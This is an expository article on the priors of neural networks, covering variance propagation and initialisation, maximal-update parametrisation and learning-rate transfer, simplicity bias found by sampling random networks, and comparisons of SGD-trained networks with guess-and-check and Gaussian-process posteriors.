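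During training, gradients pass backwards through the same weights and slopes, so each layer also multiplies the gradient's mean square by about χ. Gradients therefore vanish in the ordered regime and explode in the chaotic one. Ben Poole and colleagues analysed these regimes in 2016, and Samuel Schoenholz and colleagues connected them to training in 2017. As Bahri and colleagues recount, a network's maximum trainable depth increases as its initial variances approach the critical line.

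The critical line also matters for exact Bayesian prediction, which uses no gradients. *Deep Neural Networks as Gaussian Processes* computed NNGP predictions for a grid of weight and bias variances and found the highest accuracy near the line. Accuracy fell more sharply with distance from the line in deeper networks. Far from the line, the kernel is almost the same for every pair of different inputs, and the small differences between pairs are eventually lost to rounding error.

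### Fifty layers of ReLUs

A ReLU passes on half of the mean square of its input on average, so the variance map is simply

qₗ = σb² + (σw²/2) qₗ₋₁

Without biases, each layer multiplies the variance by σw²/2. Over fifty layers, small departures from σw² = 2 have large effects:

| σw² | Factor per layer | Variance after 50 layers, relative to the start |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 0.9 | 0.5% |
| 2 | 1 | 100% |
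| 2.2 | 1.1 | about 11,700% (117-fold) |

The slope of a ReLU is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so χ is also σw²/2, and the mean squared gradient changes by the same factors. This is why σw² = 2, known as He or Kaiming initialisation, is a common choice.

ReLU networks have no chaotic regime, because correlations tend to 1 at every weight variance. *Deep Neural Networks as Gaussian Processes* distinguishes a bounded regime, in which the variance settles at a finite, nonzero value, from an unbounded one, in which it goes to zero or infinity. For example, the variance settles at 1 when σw² = 1.8 and σb² = 0.1.

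In a bias-free ReLU network, changing σw² only rescales the NNGP kernel. As in the earlier linear example, the posterior mean given noise-free targets is therefore the same at σw² = 1.8 as at 2.2. But the choice affects the stability of training with a fixed learning rate, because gradients are tiny at 1.8 and very large at 2.2.

### Skip connections, normalisation and transformers

Skip connections keep inputs distinguishable through more layers, but they can make the variance grow. If each ReLU layer with σw² = 2 adds its unscaled output to its input, the variance doubles at every layer and grows by a factor of about 10¹⁵ over fifty layers. Multiplying each layer's output by 1/√50 reduces the total growth to a factor of 2.7.

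Layer normalisation rescales the signals for each input to a fixed variance, so the variance no longer grows or decays with depth, whatever the value of σw². In a wide ReLU network without biases, however, it does not change the correlation between the signals for two different inputs. These signals still become more alike with depth, at the same rate as before.

Batch normalisation subtracts each unit's mean over a batch of training inputs and rescales the result using the same batch. The unit's values then add up to zero across the batch, so the inputs can't all become perfectly correlated. For B inputs, the average correlation between pairs is −1/(B − 1). But the output for one input now depends on the others in the batch, so it's no longer enough to analyse two inputs at a time.

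Many transformers normalise the signal before each attention or feed-forward block, then use a skip connection to add the block's output to the unnormalised signal. Each block adds about the same variance, so the signal's variance grows linearly with the number of blocks instead of exponentially. If every block adds as much variance as the signal had at the start, the variance after fifty blocks is 51 times its initial value.

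Transformers also need to keep the items within a sequence distinguishable. An attention layer with scores near zero gives every item nearly the same output, but the skip connection adds this output to each item's original signal, which preserves the differences between items.

### Maximal-update parametrisation

A network with stable signals at initialisation may still change too much or too little during training. Maximal-update parametrisation, or μP, sets the initial weights and learning rates to keep both the signals and these changes under control as the width n grows. *Towards Scaling Deep Neural Networks with Predictive Coding* (2025) lists its three requirements: the sizes of the initial pre-activations, the output during training and the changes in the hidden features should not depend on n.

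μP differs from NNGP scaling mainly in using smaller output weights, which also let Bayesian kernels adapt at infinite width. *Global Convergence and Rich Feature Learning in L-Layer Infinite-Width Neural Networks* (2025) gives their variance as proportional to 1/n², where n is the width, compared with 1/n under standard scaling. Suppose 10,000 hidden units have outputs of typical size 1. Under NNGP scaling, the output weights have a typical size of 0.01, and their random signs make most of the contributions cancel, leaving a network output of about 1.

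Training can change the hidden units in a coordinated way, so that their contributions no longer cancel. With NNGP scaling, moving every hidden unit by 0.0125 in the direction that raises the output raises it by 1, so larger changes in the features would make the output far too large. Under μP, the output weights are 100 times smaller, so each hidden unit must move by about 1.25 to produce the same increase. The hidden features can therefore change substantially while the output stays at a reasonable size.

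Under μP, the initial output shrinks to zero as the width grows. With 10,000 units, it is typically about 0.01, so a target of 1 lies 100 standard deviations from the mean of the prior. In the infinite-width limit, the prior puts all its probability on the function that is zero everywhere. *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks* (Yang and Hu, 2020), which introduced μP, shows that this does not prevent learning. The initial error is still large when the target is not zero, and a single gradient step changes the features.

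This degenerate prior would be useless as a belief about the size of the outputs. But multiplying the outputs by √n recovers the usual Gaussian process without changing their signs, so the two scalings give the same prior over labellings for a classifier that uses only the sign of the output and has no output bias.

*A Spectral Condition for Feature Learning* (2023) expresses μP as one rule for every layer. The spectral norm of a weight matrix is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector, and the rule makes this norm proportional to √(outputs/inputs). For a layer with 10,000 inputs and one output, that ratio's square root is 0.01, whereas standard initialisation gives a spectral norm of about 1.

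### Transferring learning rates to larger models

The main practical use of μP is to avoid tuning large models directly. Practitioners find the best learning rate on a narrow network, then use μP's scaling rules to calculate the rates for a wide one. For hidden layers trained with Adam, a common variant of gradient descent, they divide the learning rate by the ratio of the wide network's width to the narrow one's.

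Hayou (2025), in *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP*, proved that learning rates transfer across widths in deep linear networks under μP. As the width grows, the best base learning rate tends to a positive constant under μP, while under standard scaling it shifts towards zero. The proof doesn't cover nonlinear networks, for which the evidence is mostly experimental.

Experiments with language models show that μP alone is not enough to make learning rates transfer across widths. In the usual version of weight decay, each training step multiplies the weights by 1 − ηλ, where η is the learning rate and λ sets the strength of the decay. If μP divides η by 16 for a network 16 times as wide, the decay per step also becomes 16 times weaker. *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer* (2025) found that learning rates transferred poorly in longer training runs of LLaMA-style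 transformers with this version, but transferred well when the decay did not depend on the learning rate. It concludes that this independent weight decay is central to successful transfer. *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) likewise cites evidence that μP helps mainly early in training, and that its benefit lasts longer only if the weight decay is adjusted.

Depth needs its own scaling rule. *Arithmetic-Mean μP for Modern Architectures* (2025) cites a proof by Samy Jelassi and colleagues that, for ReLU networks without skip connections, the largest suitable learning rate under μP is proportional to L^(−3/2), where L is the number of layers. Making a network four times as deep therefore divides this maximum by eight.

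The two main proposals for networks with skip connections both shrink each block's contribution as depth grows. Depth-μP multiplies it by 1/√L, where L is now the number of blocks, and CompleteP multiplies it by 1/L. *Spectral Condition for μP under Width-Depth Scaling* (2026) compared rules of both kinds using a combination of the optimisers Muon and AdamW. The best learning rate stayed roughly the same across depths with the CompleteP-style rule, but not with the Depth-μP-style rule. *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (2026) studies a different kind of architecture, which combines attention with state-space layers (layers that process a sequence through a running internal state).

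The 1/L factor affects the initial prior much as μP's small output weights do. At initialisation, the contributions of L blocks point in random directions and mostly cancel, so their total is about 1/√L in size. With 100 blocks, they change the signal by only about 10%, and in the limit of infinite depth the initial function doesn't depend on them. Training can align the contributions so that their total no longer shrinks with depth.

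## Experiments that sample functions from untrained networks

A kernel describes the prior through covariances between the outputs at pairs of inputs. To find out which whole functions are likely, researchers randomly sample a network's weights up to billions of times and record the function the network computes each time. Many standard networks are much more likely to compute simple functions than complex ones, but this bias depends on the architecture and the weight scale.

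### Seven inputs and 2¹²⁸ functions

*Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis, 2018) samples functions from a network small enough for the same function to appear more than once. The network has seven binary inputs, two hidden layers of 40 ReLUs and one binary output. There are 2⁷ = 128 possible inputs, so a function is a string of 128 binary labels. There are 2¹²⁸ such strings, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸, and the network can express almost all of them.

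They drew the parameters 10¹⁰ times from one distribution and 10⁷ times from each of several others, both Gaussian and uniform. If all functions were equally likely, the chance of seeing any function twice in 10¹⁰ draws would be about 10⁻¹⁹. In fact, some functions appeared over and over. When ranked by frequency, they closely followed a version of Zipf's law with no adjustable numbers:

P(f) = 1/(rank × ln 2¹²⁸)

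The choice of parameter distribution hardly affected this curve. According to the formula, the most common function has a probability of about 1.1% and the thousandth has a probability of about 1 in 89,000. If the formula held for all 2¹²⁸ functions, their probabilities would span about 39 orders of magnitude. Most of that range is extrapolation, because probabilities estimated from 10¹⁰ draws can span only about eight orders of magnitude. A function that appears once in the sample has an estimated probability of 10⁻¹⁰, but its true probability may be far lower.

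To measure complexity, Valle Pérez and colleagues used a method based on Lempel-Ziv compression. The algorithm reads the string of labels and splits it into words, where each new word is the shortest piece that has not appeared before. The complexity is

K(f) = 7 × (words reading forwards + words reading backwards)/2

where 7 is log₂ 128, and K now stands for complexity instead of a kernel. The two constant functions are assigned a complexity of 7. If the inputs are in numerical order, the function that copies its last input gives the string 010101…, which splits into 0, 1 and a remainder that repeats what came before. Its complexity is therefore 21. A string without regularities needs many more words.

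In a sample of 10⁸ draws, all the high-probability functions had low complexity. Networks with two hidden layers produced more complex functions than networks with none, because they could express more of them. With five or eight hidden layers, the distribution shifted back towards simple functions. This fits the earlier kernel calculation, in which a deep ReLU network's outputs at different inputs became more correlated as layers were added.

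### Why probable functions have short descriptions

A result from algorithmic information theory led Valle Pérez and colleagues to expect this pattern. The Kolmogorov complexity of a function is the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. No algorithm can compute it in general, so practical measures such as Lempel-Ziv only approximate it. For many maps from random inputs to outputs, the probability of an output obeys

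P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b)

where a and b depend on the map but not on f. If a = 1, adding 20 to the complexity lowers this ceiling by a factor of about a million.

The bound holds because a probable function can have a short code. Suppose we list all the functions with their probabilities and give each a codeword of about log₂(1/P(f)) bits, so that a function with probability 1/1,024 gets ten bits. Anyone who knows the architecture and the parameter prior can reconstruct the list and decode the word. Describing the function therefore takes at most about log₂(1/P(f)) bits, plus a fixed number of bits to describe the network and its prior. Rearranging this gives the bound with a = 1. The adjustable a and b allow for an imperfect complexity measure.

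The argument is strong only if the fixed term is small compared with the complexity of a typical function. Here, listing any function's labels describes it in about 128 bits, so the fixed term may not be negligible. For a network this small, the experiment has to confirm the pattern that the theory suggests. Any bias towards particular outputs must also satisfy the bound, but the theory doesn't prove that a map is biased.

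The bound is only an upper limit, so a simple function can be rare. Parity, for example, has a very short rule (output 1 if an odd number of input bits are 1), but flipping any single bit changes the output. With bits coded as −1 and 1, a wide ReLU network with two hidden layers, σw² = 2 and no biases has only about a 21% chance of giving opposite labels to two inputs that differ in one bit. Parity requires opposite labels for all 448 such pairs.

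The upper bound keeps the probability of any complex function low. Simple functions with probabilities far below the bound also contribute little to a random sample, partly because there are few simple functions. Most draws therefore give functions whose probability is fairly close to the bound on a logarithmic scale.

### Weakening the bias

In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam’s razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) varied a network's bias towards simple functions while keeping its architecture fixed, to test whether the bias helps it generalise. A correlation between simplicity and probability doesn't show this, because some other property of the network might be responsible. They used tanh networks with seven binary inputs and ten layers of width 40, and raised the weight scale σw from 1 to 8, which moves the networks into the chaotic regime, where nearby inputs move apart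 from layer to layer. In 10⁸ draws at each scale, the bias towards simple functions weakened as σw increased. With ReLUs, the bias barely changed.

Even at σw = 8, simple functions had a large advantage. Mingard and colleagues estimate that the simplest were about 10²⁵ times as probable as the average function. But there are far more complex functions than simple ones, since the number with complexity K grows roughly as 2ᴷ. The total probability of all functions with complexity K is

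P(K) ≈ (number of functions with complexity K) × (probability of each)

The number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2ᴷ. If each function has a probability proportional to 2⁻ᴷ, the two factors cancel and every level of complexity is about equally likely. The networks with σw = 1 came close to this balance. If the bias is slightly weaker and the probability falls as 2^(−0.8K), then P(K) grows as 2^(0.2K), and a draw is about a million times more likely to have complexity 150 than 50. At σw = 8, almost every draw was complex.

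The researchers then trained both kinds of network on 64 of the 128 inputs until they made no errors, and tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit the training set, and choosing among them at random would do no better than chance on the test inputs. On simple targets, the networks with σw = 1 made far fewer test errors than those with σw = 8. The networks with σw = 1 usually learned functions simpler than the target, while those with σw = 8 usually learned more complex ones. The difference in test errors shrank as the targets became more complex, and both kinds of network did poorly on very complex targets.

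Another test, with 100 training inputs, excluded every solution above a chosen complexity. Raising this limit beyond the target function's complexity made a learner without any bias steadily worse, because it allowed more functions that fit the data by accident. The networks with σw = 1 were hardly affected, since they rarely produced complex functions even when the limit allowed them.

This is better evidence than a correlation, but changing σw also changes the gradients, which tend to explode in the chaotic regime. All the networks fitted their training data, so a failure to train can't explain the difference, though the path training took could still have contributed to it. The next step is to compare the trained networks with exact sampling from the prior. Mingard and colleagues found close agreement between the two in their small system.

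### Networks that prefer complex functions

Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) found in *Neural Redshift* that the complexity of the functions a network favours depends on its components, and that not all networks share the bias towards simple functions seen in the Boolean experiments. They drew random networks with two inputs and evaluated each on a regular grid, which turns its function into a greyscale image. They measured complexity by the frequencies of the waves that add up to the image, by the order of the polynomials that add up to it, and by Lempel-Ziv compression. The three measures were closely correlated.

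| Component or change | Complexity of the random functions |
|---|---|
| ReLU | Low at every depth and weight scale tested |
| GELU, Swish and SELU (smoother relatives of ReLU) | Low, but slightly higher with more depth or larger weights |
| Tanh, Gaussian and sine units | Much higher with more depth or larger weights |
| Layer normalisation before each nonlinear function | No longer depends on the weight scale |
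| Skip connections | Very low at any depth |
| Gating, which multiplies two signals together | Higher with more depth or larger weights, even with ReLUs |
| More width | No change |

ReLUs are insensitive to the weight scale because, without biases, larger weights only stretch the function vertically. Larger weights make the steps of tanh units steeper, as in the wiggly curves that Neal drew. Some of these experiments used larger weights than is usual at initialisation, but Teney and colleagues argue that the large signals inside trained networks have the same effect.

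They also built a network with no preference among frequencies. Its hidden units are sine waves with fixed frequencies, and only their sizes and positions are adjustable. Random settings give images that look like white noise. Gradient descent can train this network, but the network generalises so poorly that it is practically useless. Training a neural network by gradient descent is therefore not enough to make it generalise well.

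The choice of components also affects which tasks a network suits. Teney and colleagues report that architectures biased towards more complex functions can be better at learning tasks such as modular arithmetic, where the output changes often as the input changes. Matching the complexity of the target helps but is not sufficient, because two networks with the same complexity score can produce visibly different patterns.

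### Transformers and noisy inputs

Random transformers share some of these biases. Teney and colleagues found that random transformers produce sequences of low complexity, and that this complexity depends on the architecture. *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions* (Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues, 2022) compared random transformers with recurrent networks using sensitivity, the average number of single-input flips that change a function's output. A constant function has sensitivity 0, copying one input has sensitivity 1, and the parity of k inputs has sensitivity k. Random transformers were more strongly biased towards low-sensitivity functions than the recurrent networks were.

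After training on Boolean functions, transformers also computed less sensitive functions than long short-term memory networks (LSTMs), a common type of recurrent network. When the target function depended on only a few inputs, transformers learned it almost perfectly even if some training labels were wrong, whereas LSTMs overfitted.

Later studies found a drawback when the noise is in the inputs. In *Trapped by simplicity*, Peters, Deng and colleagues (2026) trained networks on inputs with some bits flipped at random and tested them on clean inputs. Transformers could learn the parity of a few inputs, or the majority vote of an odd number of them, but typically failed on randomly chosen functions of a few inputs, even when their predictions on noisy validation data were nearly optimal.

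For example, suppose the label is 1 only if three particular inputs are all 1, and noise flips each input with probability 0.25. If all three noisy inputs are 1, the probability that the original inputs were all 1 is 0.75³, or about 42%. The best prediction from noisy inputs is therefore always 0, even though it is wrong for one in eight clean inputs. With parity, noise makes the prediction less certain but doesn't change which label is more likely, so the best function for noisy inputs is still the target.

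In this example, even a learner with no preference for simplicity would learn the wrong function if it had enough data, so the failure alone is not evidence of a simplicity bias. Peters and colleagues argue that the bias worsens the problem when a simpler function and the target fit the noisy data about equally well. LSTMs, which have a weaker bias, mostly failed too.

Paren (2026), in *Sometimes less is more*, compared transformers with fully connected networks on parity tasks, including some where the label agreed with the parity only part of the time. Transformers were more robust to this noise, but they struggled to learn parities over many inputs, which fully connected networks learned better. Fully connected networks also improved steadily with more data.

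This difference is hard to attribute to the priors of the two architectures. The transformer had about 35 times as many parameters, and it alone used weight decay and dropout, which randomly switches off units during training. With large data sets and a fixed number of training steps, it often failed to fit even the training data. Paren concludes that slow optimisation explains why extra data sometimes reduced the transformer's accuracy. A simplicity bias measured in random transformers would not, by itself, predict this drop in accuracy.

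### What counts as simple

These results all use proxies for Kolmogorov complexity, and each proxy has weaknesses. Lempel-Ziv complexity depends on the order in which one lists the inputs, and it is high for the digits of π even though a short program generates them. Parity has the highest possible sensitivity even though a short rule defines it.

Valle Pérez and colleagues repeated their analysis with three other measures of complexity: the size of the smallest Boolean formula they could find for each function, and two measures based on sensitivity. More complex functions were less probable on every measure. The pattern is therefore not an artefact of Lempel-Ziv compression, but because the measures are correlated, their agreement does not show which kind of simplicity makes a function probable. The parity example suggests that a short description is not enough for this, and that the function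 also needs to give similar inputs the same label.

The choice of measure matters more in large models. In *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*, Chang, Wang and Sun (2025) point out that a model's output can change a lot between two images because its outputs are large. Doubling the output of a linear function doubles this change without making the function more complex. They instead measured the ratio of a model's sensitivity to coarse detail in images to its sensitivity to fine detail. When they made the units smoother in a version of CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, this ratio rose from 1.59 to 2.42, while an earlier measure based on total output change stayed between 0.31 and 0.32.

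### Nearly constant functions

Part of the bias is towards functions that give almost every input the same label. A string with very few 1s consists mainly of long runs of 0s, so it has low Lempel-Ziv complexity. Deep ReLU networks tend to produce such strings because their outputs at different inputs are strongly correlated.

To separate the preference for near-constant functions from a preference for simplicity in general, Valle Pérez and colleagues trained a slightly smaller network on targets with exactly as many 0s as 1s. The test error still varied widely and tended to be higher for more complex targets. This is indirect evidence about the prior, since it comes from trained networks. The frequency measure used by Teney and colleagues gives more direct evidence. It ignores the constant part of a function, and random ReLU networks still score low. The preference for near-constant functions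 therefore explains only part of the bias, though neither test measures how much it explains in the Boolean experiments.

### From Boolean tables to images

One referee of the study by Mingard and colleagues objected that nobody uses a ten-layer network with seven binary inputs in practice. In the published *Peer Review File*, the researchers compare their network to the Ising model, a greatly simplified model of magnetism that still captures the main phenomenon. They also report that infinite-width calculations and a new experiment with 128 binary inputs gave similar results. These replies address the network's size better than the nature of the data, because a larger Boolean task may be no more similar to real images or text.

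Sampling is much harder with images, because two labels can be assigned to 1,000 images in 2¹⁰⁰⁰ ways, and repeated draws will almost never produce the same complex labelling twice. Valle Pérez and colleagues drew 250 random convolutional networks, recorded their labellings of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, and estimated each labelling's probability from the corresponding Gaussian process. Labellings that gave different labels to very similar inputs had lower estimated probabilities.

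One check of the Gaussian approximation used ten images of handwritten digits from the MNIST data set, which have only 1,024 possible binary labellings. In 10⁷ draws each, a network with two hidden layers of 784 ReLUs and its corresponding Gaussian process produced the labellings at almost the same rates. This supports the approximation for fairly common labellings of a few images, but it is much weaker evidence that the approximation holds for the extremely rare labellings of 1,000 images.

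Mingard and colleagues found the same general pattern with fully connected tanh networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10, where larger weight scales and greater depth gave more test errors. In 20,000 draws of a ten-layer network, raising σw from 1 to 2 made complex labellings of MNIST images much more common. When they replaced some of the training labels with wrong ones, which makes the target more complex, the advantage of the network more strongly biased towards simple functions shrank. They could not calculate the full posterior for these tasks, so the link between the prior and the trained networks rests on the resemblance to the Boolean results.

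### When the target is complex

A preference for simple functions is useful only if the target is simple in the relevant way. When Valle Pérez and colleagues trained their network on truly random Boolean functions, it did no better than guessing on new inputs, and sometimes worse. No learner can beat guessing on average over all possible targets. They reply that real tasks are highly structured, so this failure matters little in practice. That is plausible for many image tasks, but sampling from networks cannot confirm it, because it is an assumption about the world.

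Even when the right function has structure, a simpler one may fit the training data almost as well. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as a trade-off between the length of a model's description and the cost of its errors:

total cost = bits to describe the model + N × extra bits per example

where N is the number of training examples. Suppose a shortcut takes 100 bits to describe and wastes 0.3 bits per example, while the correct rule takes 1,000 bits and wastes none. The shortcut is cheaper until there are 3,000 examples, after which the correct rule is cheaper.

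Experiments tested this idea on handwritten digits whose colours often, but not always, indicated the label. The theory predicts that a network will rely on colour when data are scarce and switch to the digit's shape with more examples. With still more data, it may start using complex clues, such as hidden watermarks, that stop working in new settings. A simplicity bias can therefore encourage reliance on one unreliable clue, such as colour, and protect against reliance on another, such as a watermark. The networks broadly followed these predictions, although the theory treats training as ideal compression, which real training only approximates.

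Chang and colleagues also found that the best strength of the bias depends on the task. CLIP models with a stronger bias did better on images from unfamiliar sources, while those with a weaker bias were more robust to images deliberately altered to cause errors.

### From random draws to trained networks

Sampling can establish the shape of the prior, at least for functions that are common enough to appear in the samples or whose probability can be approximated well, but it cannot show what training does. Gradient descent might reach even a very improbable function from most starting points if each step towards it reduces the training error. Teney and colleagues make the same point about ReLU networks, in which complex functions need precisely adjusted weights that gradient descent can find but random draws almost never provide.

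They nonetheless found a strong correlation between the complexity of an architecture's random functions and that of its trained ones. This suggests the prior still matters after training, but it does not show that the probability of reaching a function through training is proportional to its prior probability. Mingard and colleagues also expect training to add biases, especially through feature learning. They use the prior to explain why large networks generalise at all, and think much of the recent progress in models such as GPT-4 probably comes from biases introduced by the optimiser.

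## Experiments comparing trained networks with random networks that fit the same data

Comparing trained networks with random networks that fit the same examples directly tests whether training follows the prior. Guess-and-check produces such random networks without computing gradients, by drawing networks from the parameter prior until one labels every training example correctly. For noise-free labels, the result is an exact draw from the posterior.

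In 2022, Ping-yeh Chiang and colleagues proposed the volume hypothesis: among the parameter settings that fit the training data, those that generalise well fill most of the volume. If so, almost any network that fits the data would generalise well, and gradient descent is mainly a fast way to find one. Otherwise, good generalisation depends on which of the fitting networks gradient descent tends to reach.

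### Why guess-and-check can generalise

Let P be the probability that a random network labels all m training examples correctly, which is the marginal likelihood for noise-free labels. A function that is wrong on a fraction ε of all inputs has a (1 − ε)ᵐ chance of getting m independent examples right, which is at most e^(−εm). On average, then, the functions with error above ε that fit the training data have a total prior probability of at most e^(−εm). All the networks that fit have a total probability of P. If e^(−εm) is much smaller than P, almost all of them must have an error below ε. This happens once ε is somewhat larger than

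−ln P / m

If the target function has a prior probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰, P is at least 2⁻¹⁰⁰, because the target fits any training set. With 1,000 examples, the bound on the error is then 100 × ln 2 / 1,000, or about 7%. Allowing for a 5% chance of an unrepresentative training set and a 5% chance of an unlucky draw raises it to 7.5%. If all labellings of the 1,000 examples were equally likely, P would be 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ and the bound would be 69%, which is higher than the 50% error of random guessing.

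The number of parameters does not appear in this bound. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, explain that guess-and-check tries about 1/P networks before it succeeds, so it resembles a search through a list of about 1/P functions. A short list is less likely to contain a bad function that fits the data by luck. They credit this reasoning to 2024 papers by Yakir Berchenko and by Gon Buzaglo and colleagues. They also regard the volume hypothesis as a consequence of the simplicity of random networks rather than a rival explanation, because whether a function generalises depends on the target as well as the training set.

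### Small networks inside large ones

The bound is useful only if the target has a reasonably high prior probability. Buzaglo and colleagues showed that it has one when a small network can compute it, because a large network can then compute it in very many ways. Their main proof requires weights from a discrete set of values. *Deep lifts* (Madhow and Wang, 2026) extended the argument to ReLU networks of any depth with continuous weights drawn uniformly from a bounded range.

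Their construction uses a few ReLUs in each layer of the large network to copy the small one, while large negative biases hold all the other units at zero. A unit that always outputs zero has no effect on later layers, so the weights leaving it can take any value. If the small network has 10 units per layer and the large one has 1,000, there are a million weights between two neighbouring hidden layers of the large network, but only the 10,000 (1%) that leave the ten copying units have to be close to particular values.

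Let the large network have L layers of n units, and the small one s layers of k units. Madhow and Wang proved that a random large network that fits m examples has, with high probability, an error of at most about

k s n L / m

ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The bound grows in proportion to the width n, whereas the number of parameters grows as n². It is still demanding. If the small network has two layers and the large one has five, the bound in this example is uninformative until there are well over 100,000 training examples.

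Madhow and Wang also allow some of the training labels to be wrong. A network can reproduce the wrong labels with narrow spikes around those inputs, which hardly change the function elsewhere. If a fraction q of the labels is wrong and the depth grows with the data set, the bound levels off at around nq. With 1,000 units per layer, the bound is informative only if fewer than about one label in a thousand is wrong.

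In *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025) studied matrix factorisation, in which the network is a product of matrices, with or without a nonlinear function between them. They proved that guess-and-check generalises better as these networks get deeper, but worse as they get wider.

A simple linear case shows how this can happen. Suppose the task is to fill in the missing entries of a matrix whose rows are all multiples of one another. If we multiply two random matrices with a wide hidden layer between them, the entries of the product become independent Gaussians, for the same reason that a wide network's outputs do. The known entries then carry no information about the missing ones, so finding a random product that fits the known entries doesn't help predict the others. But a product of many random matrices of fixed width usually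 has rows that are close to multiples of one another, which suits this task.

### What infinite-width theory predicts

In one special case, gradient training samples the posterior exactly. Take an infinitely wide network with no output bias, keep its hidden layers at their random initial values, and train only the output weights on the squared error. Let f₀ be the function at initialisation, f₀(X) the column of its values at the training inputs, and y the noise-free targets. With small steps, training ends at

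f(z) = f₀(z) + kᵀK⁻¹(y − f₀(X))

where K is the matrix of NNGP covariances between the training inputs and k is the column of their covariances with z. Because f₀ is a draw from the NNGP, f(z) has mean kᵀK⁻¹y and variance K(z, z) − kᵀK⁻¹k. These are the mean and variance of the NNGP posterior, so each random start gives one posterior draw.

Training all the layers brings in the neural tangent kernel, which measures how a small training step on one input changes the output at another:

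Θ(x, x′) = Σⱼ (∂f(x)/∂θⱼ)(∂f(x′)/∂θⱼ)

In the infinite-width limit with the usual scaling, Θ is the same in every draw and stays fixed during training. If the learning rates are scaled so that every layer contributes, Θ follows a recursion much like that of the NNGP kernel:

Θ₀(x, x′) = K₀(x, x′)

Θₗ(x, x′) = Kₗ(x, x′) + σw² E[φ′(r) φ′(r′)] Θₗ₋₁(x, x′)

The first term comes from the layer's own weights and the second from the layers below. Training now ends at

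f(z) = f₀(z) + tᵀΘ⁻¹(y − f₀(X))

where t is the column of values Θ(xᵢ, z). The starting function still comes from the NNGP, but the correction uses a different kernel. Averaged over random starts, the prediction is that of a Gaussian process with kernel Θ. The spread around this average does not match the posterior of either Gaussian process.

The two kernels can be compared in a network with one hidden layer of ReLUs, σw² = 2 and no biases. If two inputs have equal length, are 60° apart and each have a prior output variance of 1, the NNGP covariance between their outputs is 0.61, while Θ is 2 for each input with itself and 0.94 between them. When the target at the first input is 1, training only the output weights gives the output at the second input a mean of 0.61 and a variance of 0.63. Training both layers gives a mean of 0.47 and a variance of 0.65.

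Real networks are finite and are trained with larger steps, so these formulas are not enough to establish what happens in practice. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues, 2020) offers a rougher argument that if one function fills far more of parameter space than another, more starting points are likely to lead to it. The paper compares this to evolution, in which random mutation tends to reach the most common shapes of RNA molecules first. This argument holds only if the differences in volume are large enough to outweigh everything else that affects training.

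### Counting the functions that training finds

To test the argument, Mingard and colleagues trained networks with two hidden layers of 1,024 ReLUs to tell even handwritten digits from odd ones, using 10,000 MNIST images. They used stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which computes each step from a small random batch of examples, and stopped once a network made no training errors. They then recorded its labels for 100 test images and treated this list as the function, which gives 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) possible functions. They trained a million networks this way and compared the resulting functions with a million draws from the NNGP posterior.

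The two samples were very similar. The 913 functions that appeared in both made up 97.7% of the trained networks and 99.96% of the posterior draws. A few tens of functions accounted for 90% of each sample, and the frequencies of the common functions usually agreed to within a factor of ten. The average test error was 1.88% for the trained networks and 1.61% for the posterior draws.

Mingard and colleagues found strong correlations with other optimisers too, and with convolutional networks on Fashion-MNIST (a data set of clothing images). An LSTM trained on film reviews gave a reasonable correlation. The agreement tightened as the number of training images rose from 1,000 to 20,000. They also saw smaller effects that the posterior does not explain. With Adam, for example, the average error rose from 1.13% to 2.67% when they increased the batch size from 32 to 512.

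The neural tangent kernel matched SGD less well than the NNGP did, although it is the theory of gradient descent. SGD also found every function that the kernel produced in ten million draws, but only 65.8% of the SGD-trained networks computed one of these functions. This mismatch was not apparent from the kernel's average error of 1.69%. Mingard and colleagues suspect that it arises because the theory assumes an infinitesimal learning rate.

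Agreement between trained networks and the posterior also broke down when 20% of the training labels were randomised. The average error was 13.4% for the trained networks and 5.8% for the posterior draws. Functions that appeared in both samples made up 99.3% of the posterior draws but only 24.3% of the trained networks. Training still found nearly all the functions that the posterior favoured, but most training runs ended at functions that did not appear in the posterior sample.

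The figure of 10³⁰ makes the close match on clean data seem more remarkable than it is. Mingard and colleagues found that errors on different test images were nearly independent, so one can estimate a function's frequency by multiplying 100 frequencies, one for each image. Any two accurate methods that tend to fail on the same images would therefore produce similar lists of functions.

The main posterior that Mingard and colleagues used also includes more information than guess-and-check does. To get exact formulas, they treated the labels as regression targets of −1 and 1, so the posterior favours functions with outputs near those values on the training images, whereas guess-and-check requires only the right sign. In the ReLU example above, the second output is positive with probability 78% if the first is exactly 1, and 71% if the first is known only to be positive. When they conditioned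 on signs alone, they had to approximate the posterior. The correlation remained strong, but the frequencies matched less closely.

### Guess-and-check with up to 32 images

Chiang and colleagues ran guess-and-check on finite networks. Random and trained networks with similar training losses, after adjusting for the size of the weights, also had similar test errors. Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, traced this result to an unsuitable initialisation.

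They used LeNet, a small convolutional network, and 16 MNIST images of the digits 0 and 7. With each method, SGD and guess-and-check, they collected 2,000 networks that labelled all 16 images correctly. When they drew the initial weights uniformly between −1 and 1, as Chiang and colleagues had, average test accuracy was 83.6% for SGD and 82.8% for guess-and-check. With standard He initialisation, SGD reached 96.3%, while the accuracy of guess-and-check hardly changed.

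The scale of the initial weights doesn't affect guess-and-check, because it doesn't change the labels that a bias-free ReLU network gives. It does affect SGD, because large weights produce large outputs. Once all the labels are right, these large outputs make the loss close to zero and the gradients tiny, so training almost stops while some training images are still close to the boundary between the classes. With smaller initial weights, training continues and moves the boundary away from those images. The uniform initialisations that Peleg and Hein compared give the same prior over labellings, so this prior can't explain why SGD did about 13 points better with one than with another.

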